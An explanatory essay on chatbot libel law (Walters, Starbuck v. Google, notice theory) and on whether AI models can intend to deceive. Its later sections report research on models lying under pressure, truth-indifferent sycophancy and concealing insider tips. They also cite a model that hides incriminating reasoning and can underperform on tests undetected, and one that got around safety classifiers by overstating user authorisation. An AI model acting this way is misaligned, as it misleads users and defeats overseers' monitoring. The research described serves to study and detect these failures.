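Eugene Volokh, a law professor, doubts that a general warning changes what a statement means. *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from his detailed account of chatbot libel published on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that a newspaper can't escape liability by printing "We may sometimes publish inaccurate information" on its front page. People who repeat a rumour are generally liable even if they call it a rumour, and can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. Labelling the text as fiction can work, because readers then don't take it as a factual claim, but developers advertise their chatbots as useful sources of information.

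Volokh's argument and Cason's ruling are partly compatible. Riehl had received specific signs that the summary was unreliable, including a statement that ChatGPT couldn't read the document. A voter who asks what the mayor is known for gets only the standard warning about possible mistakes, and may have received correct answers to the last twenty questions. Goldman observes that if this warning alone were enough to defeat a claim, there would be little point in suing over a chatbot's falsehoods again.

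A disclaimer suggests that the company wanted users to be careful, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive them. But it also proves that the company knew about the general risk. A warning that the company wrote before the model mentioned the mayor can't show what its employees knew after the mayor complained.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says he complained to Google many times. According to his legal complaint, he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He wrote about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, that month.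 Starbuck later sent two letters, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI products, all later than the letters. Five date from 14 August 2025 and the last from 17 October. They included claims that women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, that he had a conviction for assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't argue that any of this is true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman's public reply that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", but that doesn't explain outputs from 2025.

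On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. A judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations at this stage, so Adams made no finding about what Google knew or did. Delaware courts let a claim proceed if success is possible, while US federal courts apply a tougher test and require the claim to be plausible.

Google first argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the outputs. Starbuck mentioned his children, colleagues and two strangers who had asked him about false accusations. He also cited an output from Google's AI that apparently put the number of unique users given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that Starbuck was calling the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to trust it on this point. Adams did not reject the number, since doing so would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour. It deserves little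 weight outside that procedural setting, because language models can easily generate precise figures that are false.

Google also relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after seeing evidence of which warnings Riehl received, but the Delaware court didn't yet know what warnings Google showed, where they appeared or who saw them. The judges also differ on how much the reader's belief matters. Google read *Walters* as requiring the recipient to have believed the falsehood, but Delaware law requires only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory.

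#### The letters to the legal department

Google objected to the letters as evidence of actual malice because Starbuck hadn't disclosed exactly what they said and because they had gone to lawyers, who weren't shown to be responsible for the chatbot's answers. Adams replied that the letters might have listed the very claims in the lawsuit and might have reached people who could have acted but chose not to. Adams also would not assume that everyone responsible worked outside the legal department, since managing an AI product is "certainly a team effort".

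The contents of the letters will matter a great deal if the case reaches trial. Google's AI repeated the claim about the Capitol riot four times between 15 and 27 August 2025. If Starbuck had already told the right people at Google that the claim was false, each repetition after they had had time to fix the problem is fairly strong evidence against them. The shooting appears only in the last of the 22 outputs. Starbuck could hardly have told Google in an August letter that this story was false if the model first generated it in October. At most, Google would have learned from the letters that its AI was prone to inventing crimes by Starbuck.

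#### The theory of an engineered bias

Starbuck's boldest argument is that Google designed its AI to harm him. His evidence is again something the AI generated, a statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If the statement were true, it would prove more than recklessness, because people at Google would have wanted the falsehoods.

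Adams wrote that the argument works only if the AI can examine and understand its own design, learn from this that somebody engineered it to defame people such as Starbuck, and report this accurately. It is doubtful that a model can do this, and a leading question could have produced the same text. Google said the statement probably resulted from manipulative prompts. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't reject it before Starbuck had a chance to obtain Google's documents and question its staff, and expressly allowed for it to be re-examined afterwards. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) repeats the word "sensational". When Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) dismissed the supposed admissions as "red herrings" because a chatbot's text isn't evidence of facts about its maker.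 But Volokh thought the warnings to Google's human executives and lawyers might establish actual malice.

The complaint alleges that the AI made up sources for its accusations, and Adams notes that courts have treated invented material as evidence of actual malice. This makes sense for human reporters, who know when they have invented a source. But a chatbot's invented source may be an ordinary hallucination, and it reveals nothing about what any employee knew.

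### Other cases against developers

The July ruling sent *Starbuck* to the exchange of evidence and left the question of Google's knowledge for that stage. A similar dispute over notice has since arisen in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television drama *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In the drama, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the model may have confused the two men. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google hadn't answered it when the report appeared the next day.

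Keene also counts as a public figure for this purpose, so he must prove actual malice. His amended complaint says that he complained to Google at least twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. It alleges that an AI Overview stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence. If Keene can prove this, it would be clearer evidence of knowledge than much of Starbuck's, because the same falsehood appeared again more than a year later. Other statements cited in the complaint, such as one calling him a drug and gun dealer, appear to be new. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in January that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from reading an AI Overview as fact. The court found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

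LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric, is suing Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google moved the case to federal court, and the judge had not yet ruled on a July 2025 request to send it back when Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* described the case. It could still become important, because a business that isn't a public figure might need to prove only negligence.

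Starbuck had earlier sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he was at the Capitol riot. The two sides settled that August, before any ruling, and didn't disclose the terms. According to TechYes, Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement may reflect what Meta thought a long dispute would cost, and it doesn't establish that anyone at Meta knew the claim was false.

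### Whether a notice gives the company knowledge

Starbuck and Keene both rely on a theory that Volokh worked out in 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* accepts that a developer is very unlikely to know, while designing a model, that it will defame a particular person. But if that person writes to the company to explain that the newspaper quotes in the answer don't exist and that no court has any record of the prosecution, somebody there can check. If the company does nothing and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, Volokh argues, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness.

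This follows from how courts treat newspapers. If a politician calls a reporter to say that an accusation is false and offers proof, the reporter can't decline to look at it. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had tapes that might have cleared a candidate, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that such "purposeful avoidance of the truth" could support a finding of actual malice. Volokh also compares the developer to a bookshop owner, who usually hasn't read the books but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel.

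Volokh proposes that developers filter the finished answer. A separate program would compare it with a list of claims that the company knows to be false, and block or change the answer if it found a match. The program would have to recognise paraphrases, because the model might write "guilty of taking bribes" next time. It would sometimes miss a version of the claim and sometimes block a harmless sentence about the mayor. Volokh thinks the law should require only reasonable steps, and that a company that takes them shouldn't be liable for knowing defamation if the falsehood still appears.

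The theory faces a gap in existing law. Writing before ChatGPT, Volokh (2021) found in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* that courts hadn't settled whether publishers are liable for leaving an article online after learning of an error that was innocent at first. The mayor might have a stronger case against a chatbot's developer, because an old article just stays on the website, whereas a chatbot generates the accusation again for each new user. Since the company is notified before those later answers exist, the mayor can argue that it knew of the error before it published them.

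Google argued in *Starbuck* that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, and that a letter to its lawyers doesn't prove what the people in charge of the AI knew. The second argument is a serious objection under the "brought home" rule, but it would be a poor reason to let a company ignore such letters indefinitely. A plaintiff may be able to discover who read the letter, whom they told, and who decided to leave the model alone. Internal emails showing this could be much more reliable evidence of a person's state of mind than the chatbot's remarks about its design.

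Developers may also struggle to know which notices to believe. A mayor who was in fact convicted could send one too, and an anxious developer might block a true statement. Volokh would excuse developers from investigating when the chatbot accurately reports a credible source's accusation and the subject disputes it. The case for blocking is strongest when the chatbot cites an article or court record that doesn't exist, since an employee can check that without deciding who is telling the truth.

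The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* favours a narrower version. A developer would be liable only if, among other conditions, the notice identified the exact prompt and output, the complainant proved actual harm, and the user hadn't asked for or suggested the falsehood. Excusing the company when a user asks for a fake scandal is sensible, at least for that user's article. But if the company's duty covers only the exact prompt and output, the mayor would have to send a new letter whenever the chatbot changed "bribery" to "fraud", and the mayor never sees most of those conversations.

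Calvert considers the incentives that *Walters* creates. Developers who want to win such cases have reason to warn users and reduce hallucinations, while journalists who rely on a chatbot without checking its answers may be liable themselves. That division of responsibility seems fair if a newspaper prints the falsehood, because the mayor can sue the newspaper. It protects the mayor less when thousands of voters read the claim in private and nobody republishes it. A developer with an excellent general record would also have little legal reason to correct the one falsehood that the mayor reported, unless notice affects liability.

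### Whether releasing a fallible model is itself reckless

Walters made a more ambitious claim, which would apply even if no one had notified the developer. He argued that developers know their models invent facts about real people and release the models anyway. Many people would call that reckless in everyday speech.

Suppose a developer's tests show that 2% of answers about local politicians contain an invented crime, and users receive a million such answers. The company can then be practically certain that it is spreading roughly 20,000 false accusations, which is something close to knowledge of that total by the Model Penal Code's standard. But an employee who picked one answer without reading it would have no reason to think it probably false, because the chance would be only 2%. Under the approach in *Walters*, which considers the single answer, the size of the total doesn't matter.

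A chatbot's developer knows that some of its output will be false, just as a newspaper editor knows that some of next year's articles will contain errors. If that knowledge were actual malice, the protection in *Sullivan* would disappear. The analogy is imperfect because a newspaper employs people who read the articles before publication, while the developer has chosen a process without that step. But this difference fits more naturally into negligence, where a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

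A company can also better judge whether a specific answer is likely to be false if it knows which kinds of questions its model often gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues' mathematics implies that models will do worst on obscure facts, and a company can measure this. If 70% of answers to "What crimes has this person committed?" were false for people without any record, the company would know that a typical answer of that type was probably wrong. A court following *Walters* might still require knowledge about the individual mayor, but the company would find it harder to argue that it had no way of knowing.

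For private plaintiffs, Volokh suggests treating the model somewhat like a product with a dangerous design. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, such a plaintiff might prove negligence by showing that the company unreasonably failed to include a safeguard, even if nobody had reported the specific falsehood. The plaintiff would need evidence that the safeguard existed or was feasible, which Walters failed to supply.

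Comparisons between models could provide some evidence about a developer's intent. After Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, generated a false accusation of rape against the US senator Marsha Blackburn, her office wrote to Google that its flagship Gemini model didn't do so when asked the same question. Her office concluded that the harm resulted from Google's "design and deployment choices". The comparison is reasonable evidence that Google could avoid the error in at least one product. It doesn't show that the same safeguard would have worked in Gemma, which developers can download and run themselves, or that anyone wanted Gemma to produce the accusation.

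Developers might answer that liability would make them withdraw useful products or have their chatbots refuse every question about a living person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* concedes that allowing any such claims will lead to many more, whether or not they have merit. Courts can weigh these consequences when they decide which precautions were reasonable under negligence law, but they couldn't under a rule that declared the release of any fallible model reckless.

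### Knowing the error rate, knowing the falsehood, and meaning to deceive

Much of the disagreement about whether "the company knew" arises because people use that phrase for very different states of mind. The example of the mayor's invented conviction can help distinguish them.

| State of mind at the developer | Example | Is it actual malice? | Is it an intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing an error rate | Tests show that 2% of answers about politicians contain invented crimes | No, under *Walters* | No |
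| Knowing that one claim is false | The mayor has sent proof, and responsible staff leave the chatbot repeating the claim | Probably, if they could have acted | Not necessarily |
| Designing the model to deceive | An executive orders training that makes the model accuse the mayor falsely | Yes | Yes |

The case in the middle row can meet the legal standard of fault without meeting the everyday definition of disinformation. Staff who ignore the mayor's letter may only want to save money, and would be just as happy if the chatbot never mentioned the mayor. But they would know that voters were reading a falsehood the company could stop. Under *Sullivan*, this is actual malice, but a definition of disinformation that requires an aim to mislead might not cover it. Fallis's definition could, because the company would be leaving a known error uncorrected.

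A developer can also be negligent without knowing about the falsehood. If it overlooked an obvious safeguard, it might owe a private citizen damages without having intended to deceive anybody. A verdict for Wolf River on that basis would therefore not make Google a source of disinformation in the everyday sense.

Proving an intentional design would require quite different evidence. Plaintiffs might look for instructions to the people who rate answers, training examples containing accusations that staff knew were false, or messages about which politicians to target. Showing that the model invents more crimes for one party's politicians would be a start, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had planned this, because the training text might contain more accusations against that party or less information about its politicians. Even if an engineer deliberately made the model more critical of a party,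 that wouldn't mean the engineer intended it to state falsehoods.

### The Texas law on developers' intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes the developer's purpose decisive. It applies to companies that develop AI systems and to those that deploy them, and prohibits them from doing so in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, though under the act, unequal effects alone don't prove that intent. Two other prohibitions, on infringing constitutional rights and on producing certain illegal sexual material, apply only if that was the developer's *sole* intent.

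The Act contains no general ban on false statements, so it wouldn't help the mayor even if somebody had designed the model to invent the conviction. The mayor would still have to sue for libel. A false voting date comes closer to what the Act prohibits. If a company built a chatbot purely to keep citizens from voting by giving them the wrong date, the state could argue that it was meant to impair a constitutional right. But a company that also wanted to sell subscriptions could reply that obstructing voters wasn't its only aim. A hallucinated date would fall outside the prohibition regardless of how many people it kept from voting.

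Only the Texas attorney general can enforce these rules; individuals can't sue under them. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a general description of the system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards, which is a more promising way to investigate intent than asking the chatbot. The attorney general must then give the company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. In a libel case, a company's inaction after a warning may be the best evidence of what its staff knew, but under the Texas law the state must still prove that the company had the forbidden aim in the first place.

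## The model itself

Suppose a voter asked an honest question, no operator or outsider interfered, and nobody at the company wanted the mayor accused of bribery. Then only the model could have meant to deceive the voter. If a chatbot identifies the accusation as false in its reasoning but repeats it in its answer, many people would call that a lie.

One view is that models have no intentions at all. Zhan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that deceiving someone as humans do requires a theory of mind (the ability to represent what another person believes) and an aim that the false belief would serve. They think chatbots such as ChatGPT lack both, and that users form false beliefs largely because they treat fluent text as the work of a mind. The best argument for this view is that next-word probabilities already explain the invented conviction, so adding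 an intention explains nothing more. But a complete account of the newspaper owner's neurons might explain the system prompt just as well, and nobody would conclude from it that the owner had no intentions.

Others define intention by its function, so that a system intends an outcome if that outcome explains why it behaves one way and not another. People who play against a chess program do better if they assume it is trying to capture their queen than if they think about its code. Researchers can test for this kind of intention in experiments, and judges infer a person's intent from conduct in a similar way. But the definition may be too broad, since a thermostat also adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome.

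In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to chatbots. In Frankfurt's account, liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs, so they have to keep track of the truth. Bullshitters are indifferent to it. They "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts, but they hide what they are trying to do. Hicks and colleagues call text "soft" bullshit if its source is indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit if the source also means to mislead people about its motives. They argue that a program designed to produce plausible text, with no concern for whether it is true, produces at least the soft kind. This would explain why chatbots give true and false answers in the same confident tone. However, developers also train models to be accurate, so it takes experiments to establish how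 indifferent a given model is.

### A test of intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the functional view into a formal test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knows that he will.

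In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, and U the agent's utility, a number for how well things go by its own lights. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of Y.

We can try this on the model that invents the mayor's conviction. Assume that its utility is its score under the usual grading, where a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance scores zero. Now suppose the voter will believe in the conviction whatever the model does. Guessing still scores higher than admitting ignorance, so the model doesn't intend the voter's false belief. Suppose instead that, in the cases where its guess would have been right, the model gets the point whatever it does. Admitting ignorance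 now also scores 0.1 on average, so guessing has no advantage, and the model therefore intends to score the point.

This argument depends heavily on its assumption about utility. A chatbot talking to a voter has no grader, and anyone who thinks models have no intentions would deny that training gives them any utility.

When the chatbot agrees with a user who already believes the rumour, whether the model intends the false belief depends on why users reward agreement. If they reward the sound of agreement, a correction would lose their approval even if they were certain to go on believing the rumour. The model then intends to win approval, and the false belief is a side effect. If they instead reward agreement because they dislike giving up a belief, a correction they were certain to ignore would not reduce their approval. Keeping them convinced is then a means to approval, and Ward and colleagues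 count means as intended. In their example, a robot that must operate an espresso machine to fetch coffee intends to operate the machine.

Nobody can read a chatbot's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the chatbot's behaviour changes. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, GPT-4 stopped hinting, but when the user mentioned an apple, it carried on. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". A researcher could tell the chatbot that the user will be equally happy with either answer about the mayor. If it then corrected the rumour, that would suggest it had been seeking the user's approval.

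But the added sentence may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The word "C-4" probably alerted it to what the text was, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make a bomb. Similarly, a user who claims to be happy with either answer may sound like someone who wants the truth. Ward and colleagues also assume that the system adapts nearly optimally to changes, and they accept that it is unclear how far language models do.

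Their test requires purpose in the Model Penal Code's sense. A model that foresaw the user's false belief only as a side effect would not meet it, though a person in that position would have acted knowingly.

### Answers under pressure

Several experiments test for the knowledge that separates a lie from an error. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. They pressure a model to state a falsehood with a prompt such as a request for a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that clearly contradicts them counts as a lie.

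Grok 2 lied in 63% of 1,500 such examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Newer models have long replaced all three. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often (0.60).

The method separates two of the mayor cases well. A model that answers neutral questions with "bribery", then "fraud", then "no convictions" has no belief on the matter, so its invented conviction isn't a lie. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays weren't lies for the same reason. A model would count as lying if it consistently denied the conviction when asked neutrally but confirmed it to a user who believes the rumour.

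Ren and colleagues explain that they built the intent to mislead into their benchmark's examples and didn't check for it in the model. If a prompt orders a false press statement and the model writes one, the intent may belong entirely to whoever gave the order. The model then resembles a press secretary who knows the boss is lying, which is worse than not knowing but different from having thought up the lie. The benchmark therefore provides evidence of something like knowledge, but much less evidence of intent.

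Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6% of cases. That supports their labels, but a model could give the same replies by rereading the conversation and noticing the falsehood, even if it had no aim when it wrote the statement.

### Measuring indifference to truth

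Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement they record p, the probability the model gives to its being true, and y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. Take four statements that a model considers 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% likely. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar follows the truth as closely as an honest speaker. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

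They then examined what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. In a simulated shop, an assistant could see the products' features while the shopper saw only the prices. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where it didn't, and in 20.9% of cases where the listing left this unclear. After the training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The index rose by about 0.29. The model's own probabilities had changed less than its claims, so the main change was that its claims matched those probabilities less closely, not that it had become confused about the products.

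If the chatbot that agrees with users about the mayor tells the rival's supporters that the mayor was convicted and the mayor's supporters that there was no conviction, its claims follow the user's opinion. Its index is then close to 1, which by this measure means it is bullshitting. If it told everyone that the mayor was convicted while assigning a higher probability to no conviction, that would look much more like lying, though a reader of a single conversation couldn't tell the two apart.

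Llama-3-8b is small, and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction. Commercial developers also reward accuracy, so their chatbots probably don't show an effect of the same size.

### Whether misleading someone is the reason

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov describes a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this. In a quarter of cases it announces that it will trade and conceal the fact, although nothing in it selects concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov argues that much research on deceptive models hasn't ruled out something similar in the models it studies.

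Chatbots usually pick words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and measured which of two answers each preferred before one was picked. When the selection rule allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had preferred the true one. A chatbot's "yes" about the mayor's conviction could therefore be the result of chance.

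A further experiment provides better evidence of intent. A simulated trading system that had received a secret tip about a merger was asked whether it had received non-public information. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the system's manager didn't already know about the tip. Money wasn't at stake in this comparison. The models' preferences depended on whether there was somebody to mislead, which is close to what Ward and colleagues would look for. But the effect varied greatly with the wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively phrased questions, and only 8 points and 1 point for negatively phrased ones.

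Shkolnikov also compared prompts that gave only a motive for concealment with prompts that spelled out the tactic too. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so a motive alone was far from enough to produce the same behaviour. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far has shown a deceptive aim to be the model's own, since the prompt or the training text could always have supplied it.

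That conclusion matters more for blame than for intent. People also get their aims from employers and upbringing, and an employee who adopts the boss's plan to deceive customers still intends to deceive them. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the deceiver.

Anthropic reports rare cases of similar behaviour in real use. Its internal monitoring caught its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some related behaviour made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. If a false claim of permission gets a task past a check, misleading the check is a means of finishing the task, and so intended on the functional view. The monitoring found no long-running strategic deception.

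### Evidence from inside the model

Outward behaviour may never show whether a model itself holds the intent, so some researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another copy on wrong answers only, so that it had no correct answers to contradict. Both could then give the same false answer. Nyoma measured the share of the activations' total spread that lay outside their eight strongest directions. This share averaged 0.165 for the copy that had learned the correct answers and 0.077 for the one that hadn't.

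Similar differences appeared in three ordinary models of up to 7 billion parameters when they were prompted to give false answers. In one, Phi-3-mini, the scores for instructed lies didn't overlap with those for hallucinations. In the smallest model, hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers, so the measure partly reflected uncertainty in that model.

If this held up in large models, it could help distinguish a conviction the model invented from one it "knew" to be false. It would be weaker evidence of a wish to deceive. Many of the lies Nyoma studied came from role-play prompts such as "in this story, the capital is different", and somebody who plays along with a story isn't deceiving anyone. The score still rose in those cases, so it seems to measure conflict with a known answer, whatever the reason for the conflict. Nyoma also found that models rarely lied without instructions.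 Under social pressure alone, one model gave in on only one of 27 facts it knew.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) extends this to models that act as agents. Its measurements distinguished future honest and deceptive outcomes well before the decisive act, and altering the activations made the behaviour more honest. The internal signal is therefore part of what produces the deception, so it is better evidence than a correlation. Nyoma's attempts to change behaviour this way failed. Adding the "deception direction" to an honest answer produced gibberish, and subtracting it from a lie didn't produce the truth.

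The UK's AI Security Institute has tested lie detectors more rigorously. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. A detector that finds no lie in such a model could be right. They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. One "believed" that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

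When a prompt told a model to lie, detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 81–85%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy was only 50–65%. A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A court would therefore learn little from ordering a scan of the mayor's chatbot.

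#### Written reasoning

For the chatbot that agrees with the user, the most direct evidence is the reasoning in which it marked the claim as false, which is a good sign that the correct answer was available to the model. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence of innocence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

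The problem may be getting worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall.

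Reasoning can also change the answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became less likely to recommend deception the longer they reasoned, and that rewording the question or drawing a new answer changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. It would be odd to say the chatbot had a settled plan to deceive if its agreement about the mayor disappeared whenever the user rephrased the remark. However, Liang and colleagues found that reasoning increased empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. These results are compatible, because a model can stop deceiving outright and still choose its facts selectively.

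### A model's account of its own design

Robby Starbuck's case against Google relies partly on the chatbot's own explanation of why it made an accusation, in which it "admitted" to an engineered bias. The value of such an explanation as evidence depends on whether models can introspect, that is, report on their own internal states by some route other than guessing from the conversation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The models sometimes detected the inserted pattern and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

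In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical that models can. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input text, which suggests that models detect an anomaly without identifying its source. In another type of experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well.

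Explanations of past behaviour look particularly unreliable. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, although every run had been identical up to that point and so couldn't have contained different choices. When the prompt had set a secret choice, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the answer probability. They also produced reasons for choices after the event. The survey cites psychological experiments from the 1970s in which people did this too.

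Some self-descriptions are accurate. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work in which models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking. A chatbot with a tendency to disparage conservatives might therefore be able to report that tendency. But Starbuck's theory also depends on why the chatbot has it, and Google executives' motives aren't among a model's internal states. Even a perfectly introspective model could get information about those motives only from its training text, a search or the user's questions.

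### Honesty rules for models

Developers who take no position on machine minds still write rules that treat models as speakers. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Persuasive essays and story roles that a user requests don't count. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists the main requirements. Claude should assert only what it believes, express suitable uncertainty, and avoid creating false impressions through framing or omission.

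This rule effectively determines who is making a statement. If the liar orders an article about the bribery conviction, the article is the liar's statement and not Claude's, though other rules may still forbid Claude to write it. When the chatbot itself tells a user that the mayor was convicted, the chatbot is making the statement. If it agrees against its own reasoning, it breaks the rule that it assert only what it believes. If it invents the conviction, it at least breaks the rule on uncertainty.

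OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how that company's models should behave, also tells them not to mislead users and allows role-play. The main difference is that Anthropic treats honesty as close to absolute, whereas the Model Spec has treated it more as a default that the user can relax. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to play a lying witness has agreed to hear falsehoods, but the mayor's voters have not if the user posts the witness's lines as news.

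A rule against asserting what one doesn't believe would be pointless for something without anything like beliefs, so both companies seem to accept the functional view, at least for training. This doesn't mean they think the model has a mind, since an engineer can require a lift to "know" which floor it is on without thinking that lifts have minds. Neither document makes the model legally responsible for breaking the rules.

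### Whether a model could answer for its words

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling from a higher court.

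The question affects the mayor because the actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment. If a chatbot's sentence isn't speech, its developer may have trouble claiming that protection, and the mayor might win by proving only negligence. The argument from users' rights avoids this result by holding that the Constitution protects the text for the sake of the people who read it, so no one has to show that a mind produced the sentence.

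Even if a court found that the model had intended to deceive the voter, the mayor couldn't collect damages from it. A model is a file of numbers that runs on somebody's computers. It owns nothing and has no legal capacity to be sued. A court could order the company to delete it, but the loss would fall on the company. Users seem to reason similarly. In a survey of 220 people and 12 interviews, Zhan and colleagues found that participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible for ChatGPT's deceptive answers, and users to a lesser extent.

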